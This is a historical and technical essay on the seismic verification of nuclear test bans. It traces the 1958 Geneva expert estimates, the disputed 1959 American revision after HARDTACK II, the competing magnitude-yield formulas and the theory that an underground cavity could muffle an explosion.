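# Expert Doubts about Verification in the Nuclear Test-Ban Debates

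## How underground nuclear tests are detected and what a test ban must verify

A nuclear test ban is an agreement between states to give up some or all nuclear test explosions. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened formal negotiations on one in Geneva in October 1958. In 1963 they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They left out underground tests largely because they disagreed over inspections, a dispute that grew out of technical advice. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories and their allies had told the government that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Similar doubts were among the reasons the US Senate rejected a comprehensive treaty in 1999. The doubters often gave numbers, such as how many earthquakes a year would be mistaken for explosions, or how small a test would have to be to escape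 detection. Seismologists have since measured many of these quantities, so the advice can be compared with the results.

Underground tests are the hardest to detect because so little escapes from them. A test in the open air gives off sound, radio waves and radioactive debris, and a test in the ocean sends sound a long way through the water, but a deeply buried explosion may release nothing. The United States showed this on 19 September 1957 with RAINIER, a Nevada test whose radioactive products all stayed in the ground. Its yield, the energy of the explosion, was 1.7 kilotons. (A kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT; the Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kilotons.) For a distant observer, the main evidence of such a test is the shaking of the ground.

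### Waves, magnitude and yield

The fastest wave from an explosion or an earthquake is the P-wave, short for *primus*, or "first". It travels through the deep interior of the Earth as a pulse of compression, much as sound travels through air. S-waves come later and shear the rock sideways. Surface waves spread along the top of the Earth and oscillate about once every twenty seconds, while a P-wave recorded far away typically oscillates between once every two seconds and five times a second. Analysts can locate the source of a P-wave from its arrival times at enough stations. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that the negotiators and advisers of 1958 to 1963 considered P-waves almost exclusively, although the method that later worked best needs surface waves as well.

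P-waves are strong out to about 1,000 kilometres and weak or missing between 1,000 and 2,000, where a layer in the upper mantle bends them away. They are strong again farther out, so the United States could monitor Soviet tests from outside Soviet territory. Monitoring that a state does by itself, with tools such as distant seismometers and satellites, is called national technical means. Stations inside the other country would pick up the stronger signals from close by, but they need that country's consent.

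To state the size of an event, seismologists measure the amplitude of a wave, correct it for distance and for conditions at the station, and take the logarithm. The result is the seismic magnitude. One unit of magnitude is a tenfold change in amplitude. For underground explosions, magnitude *m* and yield *Y* in kilotons are related by a simple formula:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The slope *b* is the magnitude that a tenfold increase in yield adds. Seismologists can't calculate either constant reliably from first principles, so they fit both to explosions of known yield, and the values differ from place to place. Richards and Zavales give later values of *a* = 3.92 and *b* = 0.81 for wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock, at the Nevada Test Site, and *a* = 4.45 and *b* = 0.75 for the Balapan area of the main Soviet site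 near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. An explosion of magnitude 5.0 would have a yield of about 22 kilotons by the Nevada formula and a little over 5 kilotons by the Kazakh formula. An analyst who applied Nevada's constants to a Balapan test of that magnitude would therefore overstate its yield about fourfold.

Part of the difference comes from the rock around the device. Hard rock transmits the explosion's energy more efficiently than loose ground. In the early 1960s American scientists found that a test in loosely compacted alluvium gave a signal one-seventh as large as the same test in tuff and one-fourteenth as large as in granite. Their predictions for untried rock could be badly wrong. They had expected salt to give a weaker signal than tuff, but in December 1961 the 3-kiloton GNOME test, in salt in New Mexico, produced clearly larger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada tuff. The rest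 of the difference comes from the rock along the wave's path. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1988), in the *Executive Summary* of its seismic study, explained that the rock deep beneath Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the wave, while the old, cold rock beneath the Soviet site transmits it strongly. These effects mostly shift *a*. The slope also varies, because a larger explosion puts relatively more of its energy into slow vibrations that the usual P-wave measurement misses, and the size of this effect depends on the rock and the depth of burial.

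Small errors in magnitude become larger errors when converted into kilotons. A reading 0.3 units too high overstates the amplitude by a factor of two and the yield by a factor of about two and a half. Arguments over the constants used in the conversion were therefore also arguments about what a treaty could limit. They began in earnest in 1959, when there were only a handful of underground explosions to fit the constants to.

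### Detection and identification

Detection means noticing and locating a seismic event, and identification means telling whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. People who argue about test bans have often treated the two as the same, which causes a good deal of confusion because detection is much easier.

Noise limits detection. Seismometers are sensitive enough to register wind, ocean waves and rush-hour traffic, and an explosion's signal has to stand out above them. It can do so even from far away. On 11 July 1985, a group of instruments in Norway recorded a Soviet explosion of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about thirty times the noise. Analysts must also work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. This is not trivial, because around ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves about as large as RAINIER's.

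Seismologists first check a seismic event's location and depth. An event hundreds of kilometres down, or where nobody could have drilled, is an earthquake. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, location and depth alone were enough to identify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes. Seismologists classify the rest by how the source moved the rock. An explosion pushes outward in every direction at once, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slip past each other, pushes in some directions and pulls in others.

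In 1958 the experts hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the first motion of the P-wave. An explosion should first push the ground up at every distant station, while an earthquake should first pull it down in at least some places. The principle is sound, but the method worked poorly because P-waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the trace moved first. A better method compares the magnitude measured from surface waves with the magnitude measured from P-waves, because explosions generate relatively weak surface waves. In measurements from Nevada that Richards and Zavales reproduce, earthquakes produced surface waves more than six times as large, on average, as explosions with the same P-wave magnitude. Seismologists were only beginning to publish such results in 1963, too late to affect that year's treaty.

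Much of the argument about inspections arose from the number of unidentified events, which instruments detect but cannot classify as earthquakes or explosions. This number grows quickly as monitoring extends to smaller explosions, because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. By 1962, American estimates put the number of shallow earthquakes in the Soviet Union at about 40 a year above magnitude 4.75 and about 170 above magnitude 4.0. With the later Nevada constants, those magnitudes correspond to roughly 10 kilotons and a little over 1 kiloton. A government that wanted to police tests of 1 kiloton instead of 10 therefore had to sort through about four times as many earthquakes, using weaker signals.

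Mine and quarry blasts must also be distinguished from nuclear tests. Industrial blasts of 1 to 10 kilotons occur less than once a year, but smaller ones are routine, and a chemical explosion resembles a nuclear one more than an earthquake does. Quarry operators usually fire a row of charges a fraction of a second apart, which may leave a recognisable pattern, but the absence of that pattern doesn't prove that an explosion was nuclear. Identifying an event also requires a clearer signal than detecting it. The physicist David Hafemeister, in *Summing Up*, a set of questions and answers on the 1996 treaty, put the difference for distant stations at about half a unit of magnitude, or a factor of about four in yield.

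### Three kinds of claim

An expert who says that a test ban "cannot be verified" may mean one of three quite different things.

An expert may doubt the instruments, claiming that a given network would miss, or fail to identify, an ordinary explosion below a certain yield. This claim can be tested by waiting for explosions of known size or by setting them off.

An expert's doubt about verification may concern evasion. A state could cheat by timing its test to coincide with a large earthquake, passing it off as a mining blast, or "decoupling" it, which means setting it off in a large cavity that muffles the signal. Experiments and experience can settle, at least in principle, the physical question of how much a cavity muffles the signal and the engineering question of whether miners could dig it and dispose of the spoil unnoticed. They cannot settle whether a government would run the risk,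 and the Office of Technology Assessment conceded that judgements about motive enter any list of "credible" evasions.

An expert's doubt may also be about how much undetected cheating is tolerable, which seismology can't answer. Some explosions will always be too small to detect, so a government must set an adequacy standard that specifies the smallest violation it insists on being able to detect, how reliably, and how soon. The standard depends on what the government expects to gain from the treaty, what it fears from the other side, and what would happen without a treaty.

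Any of these claims can be right while the others are wrong. A seismologist may greatly overestimate the number of confusing earthquakes and still be correct that a cavity muffles an explosion. A theorist who is right about the muffling may still be wrong about the mining needed to make the cavity. Witnesses could also accurately cite different figures from the 1988 assessment of monitoring the Soviet Union, because the figures depended on assumptions about evasion, station locations and treaty restrictions. Without evasion, stations outside the country could identify explosions of about 1 kiloton. Against a determined cheater, the yield that outside stations could monitor with high confidence rose to 10 kilotons. With stations inside the country and suitable treaty restrictions, most experts put it at around 5 kilotons.

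Monitoring gathers evidence of what a state does, while verification is the partly political judgement of whether the state complies. Richards and Zavales argue that the trouble in the test-ban debates has come when experts move from evaluating technical capabilities to judging whether those capabilities are acceptable, which is outside their expertise.

Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, made the best-known attempt to set a standard for verification in 1988, when the Senate was considering a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the CTBT* (2009), he considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to act and deny the violator the benefit of cheating. A senior intelligence official used much the same test for the treaty in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select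 Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring*. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports that the Reagan administration replaced the "adequate" verification of the 1970s with "effective" verification, by which it meant a stricter standard that gave on-site inspection more weight.

Nitze's definition requires detecting only militarily significant violations, and people who agree on the seismology disagree about which violations those are. Nitze had faced this question long before, in 1962, when he headed a panel as an assistant secretary of defense. The panel estimated that a proposed monitoring system would detect tests down to 1.5 to 3 kilotons in tuff and 10 to 20 in alluvium. He argued that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons development below those levels. Hafemeister, writing after the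 1996 treaty, accepted a threshold of about 1 kiloton, arguing that full-scale tests of hydrogen bombs, or of the boosted fission devices that trigger them, exceed it. He was also applying a different standard from Nitze's, since he considered what sort of weapon a state could still prove would work rather than what an established nuclear power might still learn.

The detection threshold that experts quote also depends on the confidence level they choose. Hafemeister notes that American intelligence agencies usually quote the magnitude at which they would detect 90 percent of events. Quoting the magnitude at which they would detect half would lower the threshold by about half a unit in well-covered regions, with the same network. A government that fears being cheated will prefer the 90 percent figure, but a potential cheater has good reason to consider the lower one, since a test of that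 size would still have an even chance of being detected.

### Who gave the advice

The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, developed, made and tested American nuclear weapons. Its Los Alamos laboratory, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, was a younger rival to Los Alamos and the base of Edward Teller, the most prominent scientific opponent of a test ban. Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, engineered the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and later modelled how well monitoring networks would perform. The RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force, supplied theorists, notably Albert Latter. The Air Force ran the seismic monitoring of foreign tests, and its seismologist Carl Romney told Congress what that monitoring could achieve. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which Eisenhower set up in November 1957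 after the launch of Sputnik, gave him a very different opinion. On the committee, the physicist Hans Bethe argued for a ban.

The weapons laboratories were hard to do without because they fired the explosions and knew the yields, which were needed to fit *a* and *b*, the constants relating seismic magnitude to yield. They also knew better than anyone what a weapons designer could learn from a small test. There was little expertise outside the laboratories. In 1958 only a few tens of institutions worldwide practised seismology, and before 1960 the whole field received about $0.7 million a year in national support in the United States.

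The same laboratories stood to lose the most from a ban. Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos, described testing as "intimately intertwined" with weapons design, and a ban would have taken away designers' means of proving their work. What laboratory scientists told the government therefore deserves close scrutiny, though their interest in testing does not make them wrong. The camps were also never as separate as their institutions suggest. Bethe, for example, had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war. Seismologists had interests too, since doubts about monitoring brought them more federal research money than they had ever received.

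### The treaties

- 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.
- 1974, Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 3 July. It limits underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. The Senate gave its consent only on 25 September 1990, as van der Vink and Paine record.
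- 1976, Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty. The same two states signed it on 28 May. It applies the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for purposes such as excavation, and the Senate consented to it on the same day in 1990.
- 1996, Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT). It opened for signature on 24 September and bans all nuclear explosions, which the United States reads as a limit of zero yield. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, a history that Péczeli and Goodwin (2020), in *Technical Issues in the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Ratification Debate*, review for Livermore. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states, the United States among them, have ratified it, and it has not done so.

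## The 1958 Geneva estimates and the 1959 American revision

Early in 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, appointed a committee to find out whether anyone could monitor a test ban. Hans Bethe chaired it, and its members came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. In April the Bethe panel reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, backed by mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel also judged that a ban would carry little risk for the United States and bring large political advantages, although it included no diplomats or political scientists.

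The panel had data from only one underground nuclear test, RAINIER, then about six months old, and the records of it were sparse. Livermore had prepared the shot quickly, to see whether it could test weapons without fallout, and had not set it up to measure how well distant stations would detect it. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the negotiations based partly on interviews with the participants, write that several stations within about 650 miles picked up the explosion but only two beyond that distance did. The farthest was in Alaska, some 2,350 miles away, and people there probably would not have noticed the signal if they had not known about the test in advance. The Atomic Energy Commission made matters worse by announcing that nobody had detected RAINIER beyond 250 miles. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres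 based on the Alaskan record, which also contains many other signals of about the same size from the same day.

Specialists disagreed about how much they could learn from one explosion. In June 1958 a Senate subcommittee published the answers of 35 seismologists, geophysicists and geologists to a questionnaire on detection. Some said that seismic stations could detect underground explosions, some said they could detect a few, and others said it was too early to generalize. Estimates of the number of stations needed inside the Soviet Union ranged from ten to well over a hundred. Frank Press, a leading seismologist at the California Institute of Technology, thought that even a hundred stations might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more.

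Much of that spread arose because nobody in the administration had decided what size of secret test the United States could tolerate, so each expert supplied his own figure. The National Security Council spent about forty-five minutes on the Bethe panel's findings, but only about five of those minutes on detection.

### Three networks

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the American delegates to treat their task as purely scientific. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led them, and their State Department advisers were junior officials. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet scientists, but their delegation also included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat.

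The experts agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and in the sea. Underground tests determined the size of the network, and the Western scientists accepted only one way of identifying them, the first motion of the P-wave. They required five stations to each receive a signal strong enough to show whether the ground had first moved up or down. A weaker explosion gives a readable first motion over a shorter distance, so meeting this requirement takes stations that are closer together, and halving the distance between them takes about four times as many.

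Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. He based their spacing on how far away instruments can pick up the sound of an explosion in the air, and he expected existing earthquake observatories to fill the gaps underground. The Western delegates thought the observatories' equipment inadequate and their staff a risk, because an operator could reverse the trace on a seismograph by switching a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. The Western side estimated that the Soviet network alone would detect and identify 5 percent of underground explosions of one kiloton, 50 percent at five kilotons and 90 percent at twenty.

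The Americans asked two young physicists, Harold Brown of Livermore and Richard Latter of RAND, to design an alternative. They asked for 90 percent at one kiloton, applied the five-station rule, and arrived at about 650 stations. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept such a network.

Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, then presented a third design that the Western delegations had agreed among themselves. It raised the yield at which the network had to work well from one kiloton to five. This cut the number of land posts to between 160 and 170, with about ten ships to cover the oceans. Each land post would have an array of about ten seismometers. The posts would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and about 1,700 kilometres apart in quiet continental regions.

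In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, Scoville, an adviser to the American delegation, gives the Soviet figure for a five-kiloton network as 130 posts. The two sides were therefore much closer than their opening positions of 100 and 650 suggest. The Soviet scientists accepted the Western number just before the end, although it meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory, each with thirty or more staff. Scoville had gone to Geneva with colleagues who suspected that Moscow wanted a network it could evade, but he came away thinking otherwise, partly because the Soviet delegates had pressed for good performance at one kiloton. This inference is weaker than he made it sound, since those delegates had also proposed far too few stations to achieve that performance.

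The agreed report estimated that the network would correctly identify as earthquakes about 90 percent of continental earthquakes with signals equivalent to a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage at one kiloton. An explosion would be among the unidentified events, and only inspectors who found radioactive debris could prove what it was. The experts expected 20 to 100 unidentified events a year at five kilotons and above. According to Richards and Zavales, the lower number was the Soviet estimate and the higher one was the American.

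On that basis the conference declared that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". Fisk had tried hard to learn from Washington whether the five-kiloton network was an acceptable risk, but had received no answer. Jacobson and Stein compare how the experts treated deep underground explosions and explosions at very high altitude. The experts gave percentages for deep underground explosions with data from only one test, but declined to recommend any means of detecting the high-altitude ones, on which the United States had no data when the conference met.

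### What HARDTACK II changed

That autumn the United States fired eight underground shots in Nevada as part of the HARDTACK II series. Two of them, LOGAN (5 kilotons, 16 October) and BLANCA (19 kilotons, 30 October), gave seismologists enough data to assess the Geneva network. The treaty negotiations opened the day after BLANCA. Carl Romney headed the panel that evaluated the results, as he had for RAINIER.

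The new shots showed that the seven stations nearest to RAINIER, which had been used to estimate its magnitude, had given readings that were too high. The original calculation had left out three other stations within the same radius that recorded nothing, and leaving out the stations with the weakest signals makes an average too high. Romney's panel lowered RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, and put the magnitudes of LOGAN and BLANCA at 4.4 and 4.8. The correction of 0.19 was about half the stated margin of error of 0.4 either way.

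The first motions were also weaker than expected. The experts had assumed that analysts could read a first motion if it was twice as large as the background noise, but the Americans now wanted it to be three times as large. With a smaller margin, noise could hide the first upward push of an explosion. An analyst would then mistake the downward swing that follows for the start of the signal and classify the explosion as an earthquake.

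Officials discussed the findings on 30 December. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that the signals were about 60 percent as large as RAINIER had led scientists to expect. Seismologists convened by the Air Force's monitoring office had concluded, from data they admitted were inadequate, that the experts' claims for 5 kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20". Fisk explained that the network's ability to detect explosions had hardly changed, but its ability to identify them had fallen. He added that more tests might raise or lower the figures.

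The American delegation gave the Soviet Union a working paper on 5 January 1959 stating that there were about twice as many earthquakes equivalent to a given yield as the experts had believed, and that unidentified events of five kilotons and above would be at least ten times as numerous. The additional earthquakes account for only a factor of two in that increase, so the rest must come from failures to identify them. If the network would have left one earthquake in ten unidentified under the earlier estimates, it would leave about one in two under the new ones.

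Romney gave still higher numbers to a Senate subcommittee on 28 January. He put the unidentified events at 700 to 3,000 a year, with 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China (Jacobson and Stein give 100 to 600). His worldwide figures are at least thirty times those of the Conference of Experts, although Jacobson and Stein report him as giving a factor nearer 15. The difference matters because, if earthquakes were twice as common as the experts had thought, a network that identified none of them would have left only twenty times as many unidentified events. To reach a factor of thirty, Romney must have started from a still larger number of earthquakes.

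At first, not all American scientists considered the findings serious. Those who briefed the Western negotiators in Geneva shortly after Thanksgiving regarded the changes as within experimental error. The President's Science Advisory Committee, where a ban had its strongest scientific support, examined and approved both the new magnitude and the stricter rule for first motion, though some members later felt they had acted too hastily. People who wanted to continue testing were therefore not solely responsible for the revision, but they soon used it. On 23 December, before the Soviet Union had heard about the findings, the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to the State Department that the United States should now seek a ban on atmospheric tests alone.

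The American government had little choice about disclosing the new data. Eisenhower's first reaction was that it had to tell the truth to the other side and to the public, and opponents of a ban would probably have leaked the findings anyway. The government presented the data without proposing a way to repair the network, because its departments could not have agreed on a reasonable one. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the data "spread a pall over the negotiations from which they never completely recovered".

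### The dispute in Technical Working Group 2

For most of 1959 the Soviet Union refused to discuss the new data. It agreed to do so in November, and American, Soviet and British scientists met as Technical Working Group 2 from 25 November to 18 December. Fisk and Fedorov again led their delegations. Fisk wanted to update the 1958 estimates, and Fedorov wanted to keep them as the agreed basis for a treaty. The Americans had done little further analysis of the HARDTACK II records since January.

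One dispute was over the Benioff seismograph, the standard American instrument for short-period waves. According to Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, which is based on the verbatim records, the Soviet scientists argued that the Benioff did not meet the specification in the 1958 report, and that records made with it were therefore irrelevant to the Geneva network. In the second week the delegations discovered that the Russian and English texts of the specification differed. Each side had read it as describing the kind of instrument its own stations already used.

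The Americans then had a seismograph built to the Soviet interpretation of the specification and set it up in Oklahoma on 9 December, next to one like those they had used in Nevada. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours. The new instrument showed the first motion much less clearly than the other, but the Soviet scientists did not withdraw their objection.

They had a stronger case about the stations. Fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded LOGAN and BLANCA had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and their readings were widely scattered. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion, arguing that waves in this "shadow zone" are unreliable. He also wanted to leave out two stations in southern California whose readings were far below the others. His selection gave BLANCA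 an average magnitude of 5.1, compared with the Americans' 4.8. Romney insisted on using all the data. John Tukey, the statistician on the American side, told the meeting that his profession would look "in a very peculiar way" at anyone who followed Riznichenko's procedure.

Both objections have some merit. The mantle weakens P-waves at roughly those distances, so stations there tend to understate an explosion's size unless analysts correct for it. But analysts who choose which readings to drop after seeing them can get almost any average they like, and RAINIER's inflated magnitude had come partly from ignoring stations that recorded nothing. The delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. Charles Richter had defined his original scale only for local earthquakes. Seismologists had since extended it to distant ones, and the three resulting scales did not quite agree.

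These choices determined the curve that each side drew through the data to relate magnitude *M* to yield *Y* in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + 2/3 log *Y*

The American scientists had used TAMALPAIS, a small shot of 72 tons, to construct their formula. The Soviet scientists excluded the data for the smaller explosions and recalculated some of the magnitudes.

At one kiloton the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2, a difference of 0.55. If earthquakes become ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, the American formula implies 10<sup>0.55</sup>, or about 3.5, times as many earthquakes at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The counts that Barth reports differ by a similar factor, 3.4. The Americans gave 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide, and the Soviet side at first gave 7,400. (The Conference of Experts had estimated 10,000.)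 The two sides could thus differ by thousands of earthquakes a year while largely agreeing on how often earthquakes of a given magnitude occur. The Soviet delegation's final count, 3,000, is too low for the formulas alone to explain.

The disagreement was greatest for small explosions. At five kilotons the formulas differ by about 0.3 magnitude units, which doubles the number of earthquakes of comparable size. They give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons. Neither side had a well-measured test between the 72 tons of TAMALPAIS and the 1.7 kilotons of RAINIER, so their figures for one kiloton depended heavily on the slope they chose for their formulas.

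The literature attributes two different formulas to Romney. The one with 3.65 appears in his 1959 paper *Amplitudes of Seismic Body Waves from Underground Nuclear Explosions*, which reports that beyond 100 kilometres the amplitude of the waves is proportional to the yield. This proportionality gives the formula its slope of 1. Latter, Martinelli and Teller offered a theoretical reason for it in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (1959). They assumed that the region of violently disturbed rock close to the explosion is similar in every case, and that the rock beyond passes on only slow vibrations.

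Richards and Zavales instead cite *M* = 3.9 + 2/3 log *Y*, from a paper Romney gave at a symposium in October 1960, and say he was "apparently" using it in this period. This formula has the slope that the Soviet scientists had argued for. It fits the published American magnitudes of RAINIER, LOGAN and BLANCA to within 0.05, while the 1959 formula is off by almost 0.2 for RAINIER.

The American count in the January 1959 testimony may rest on the 1960 formula as easily as on the earlier one. Richards and Zavales report that Romney counted 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more. By the tenfold rule, that means about 25,000 above magnitude 3.9, the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in the 1960 formula. If the count does rest on that formula, its close match with the ratio of 3.5 is partly luck.

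Bethe and Albert Latter also presented the theory that a large cavity could muffle an explosion. Latter estimated a factor of up to 300, while the Berkner panel, which Killian had appointed to look for improvements to the network, estimated about ten. Many of the American scientists considered muffling a more serious problem than the HARDTACK II results.

The group could not agree on a joint assessment, so it issued a short procedural report, an agreed list of possible improvements, and three national statements. Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans included both supporters and opponents of a ban. He found no sign that the Americans had instructions to disagree, or that the Soviet scientists did not believe their own arguments. The British statement generally supported the American conclusions but dissented on the magnitudes and the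 number of equivalent earthquakes, the two subjects on which the Soviet criticism was strongest.

### The estimates and later measurements

The correct formula for Nevada turned out to lie almost exactly halfway between the two. The table compares both with the later formula for explosions in wet tuff, *M* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*.

| Yield | American formula | Soviet formula | Later Nevada formula |
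|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 |
| 19 kilotons (BLANCA) | 4.93 | 5.05 | 4.96 |

Agreement to the second decimal place means little because the scales were in dispute in 1959. Still, the American formula underestimated how easily small explosions could be detected, and the Soviet formula overestimated it by about the same amount.

Nevada, however, was the wrong place to take measurements for monitoring the Soviet Union. A one-kiloton explosion at Balapan later turned out to have a magnitude of about 4.45, higher than even the Soviet formula predicted. An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton explosion under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter said he did not accept the report because it came without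 confirming details. Richards and Zavales find it entirely plausible because they would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of around 4.5.

The American count of earthquakes was much too high. The modern figure for magnitude 4 and above is about 7,500 a year, compared with Romney's 20,000. Applying the later Nevada formula and the tenfold rule to the modern figure gives about 9,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada. The Conference of Experts' estimate of 10,000 was close to this. The Americans' estimate of 25,000 was nearly three times the right number, and the Soviet delegation had replaced a reasonable first estimate of 7,400 with 3,000, about a third of the right number.

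Some Americans knew at the time how weak these counts were. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist on the delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that seismologists had good information on small earthquakes only for California and New Zealand. He said the uncertainty in extending it to the Soviet Union was considerably larger than the whole change HARDTACK II had made, and he thought the United States had probably overemphasised the new data.

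The estimates for the Soviet Union were based on earthquake records from 1932 and 1936, which suggested about 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 600 above 4.0. By July 1962, better records had reduced both numbers by more than half. When the Defense Department conceded in a booklet that there might be "substantially fewer earthquakes" than expected, Time called it quite a switch, because the department had usually taken the other side.

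Romney's estimate of 100 to 500 unidentified events in the Soviet Union and China also proved far too high. Richards and Zavales write that the number was approximately zero by the early 1970s. Part of that difference was error in 1959 and part was later progress. Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes by a factor of about 2.7. His 1960 formula also gives a five-kiloton explosion a magnitude of 4.37, while the later Balapan formula gives 4.97, and earthquakes of the higher magnitude are about four times rarer. Correcting for both lowers his range to roughly 10 to 50 a year, though the reduction would be smaller for a test in softer ground than Balapan's.

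To identify the remaining events, seismologists needed to compare surface waves with P-waves, a method nobody had yet proposed in 1959, so Romney could not have counted on it. But he could have given Congress a much wider range, since one end of it depended on earthquake statistics that his colleagues knew to be poor. He also expected a dense worldwide network to detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but later networks with fewer stations reached 3 to 3.5.

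The errors did not hurt his career. The publisher of his memoir, *Detecting the Bomb* (2009), says he received an Air Force award for exceptional civilian service in 1959, the year of the testimony, and honours under Presidents Johnson and Carter.

He and his colleagues were right about first motion. The method proved even less reliable than they said, and it could not have identified 90 percent of earthquakes, as the 1958 experts had promised. Richards and Zavales nevertheless estimate that the experts' network could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, better than the stated aim of magnitude 4, though it would have relied on methods that the experts did not have. The Soviet scientists had been closer to right about methods. In 1958 they wanted to use other features of the signal besides first motion, but the Western delegates refused because nobody had shown that those worked.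 The Soviet scientists also said throughout, correctly, that detection would become easier as science advanced.

The Soviet scientists' evidence and arguments were often poor. Scoville recalled that Nikolai Semenov, a Nobel laureate, once suggested that some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. Fedorov announced in 1958 that Soviet instruments had detected 32 explosions in that summer's American tests in the Pacific. The United States had planned 32, but two had failed to go off, so the Americans concluded that his figure came from some other source, possibly intercepted radio messages. In 1959 Fedorov's delegation proposed rules for deciding which events were suspicious enough to inspect. The American scientists objected that those rules would have classed both LOGAN and BLANCA as earthquakes.

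Bethe, the leading optimist on the American side, had presented calculations to the Conference of Experts to show that setting off an explosion in an underground cavity could not significantly weaken its seismic signal. In December 1959 he told the working group that the calculations were "not correct".

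## The theory that a cavity could muffle an explosion

By the time Bethe withdrew his calculations, theorists at RAND had reached the opposite result. According to Barth, they had taken up the problem in 1958 at Edward Teller's suggestion. In a RAND report in March 1959, Albert Latter and three colleagues concluded that a state could hide a very large underground test by setting it off in a very large hole.

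In an ordinary underground test, the device sits in close contact with the rock, and physicists call the explosion "coupled" or "tamped". The explosion melts and crushes the nearby rock and pushes it permanently outward, and the edge of this damaged zone acts as a large source of seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas expands before it presses on the walls, so the pressure may be low enough for the rock to stay elastic, flexing and springing back. Most of the energy then stays in the cavity as compressed gas, and far less of it becomes seismic waves.

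The decoupling factor is the ratio of the signal from an explosion tamped in rock to the signal from the same explosion in a cavity. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council technical study for the US government, calls an explosion "fully" decoupled if it doesn't stress the rock beyond its elastic limit anywhere. Even then, some waves escape, and enlarging the cavity further doesn't reduce them.

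In *Concealment of Underground Explosions*, Latter (1960) estimated that a cavity in salt or hard rock would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 300, compared with a tamped explosion in Nevada tuff. He and his colleagues had based the figure on how far RAINIER moved the ground and how much seismic energy it released, so their theory depended on the same single test as the Geneva network. Construction engineers had said that cavities for 100-kiloton explosions were feasible. If the size of the waves is proportional to the yield, as Latter's scaling law held, a muffled 100-kiloton explosion would produce waves the size of those from a tamped explosion of a third of a kiloton, too small for the Geneva network to detect.

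### The reception in 1959

The Berkner panel reported on 16 March 1959 and was much less alarmed. It thought a cavity could probably reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, depending on the rock. That would still have mattered a great deal, since a 20-kiloton explosion would have looked like one of 2 kilotons. Better instruments and more stations might have made up for a reduction of that size, though hardly for a factor of 300.

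Bethe defended the theory in Technical Working Group 2 even though it made the ban he wanted harder to police. According to Richards and Zavales, he later recalled that the Russians seemed stunned by the "big hole" because it implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

Fedorov at first refused to discuss the subject. When the Americans insisted, his colleagues disputed their hydrodynamics. The seismologist Konstantin Goubkin concluded that a large cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal, and Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even strengthen it. Fedorov also pointed out that Latter had written a book with Teller against a test ban, and asked whether he had come to help achieve a ban or to prevent one. The question was a fair one to ask about Latter, but it had no bearing on the physics, which Bethe also defended.

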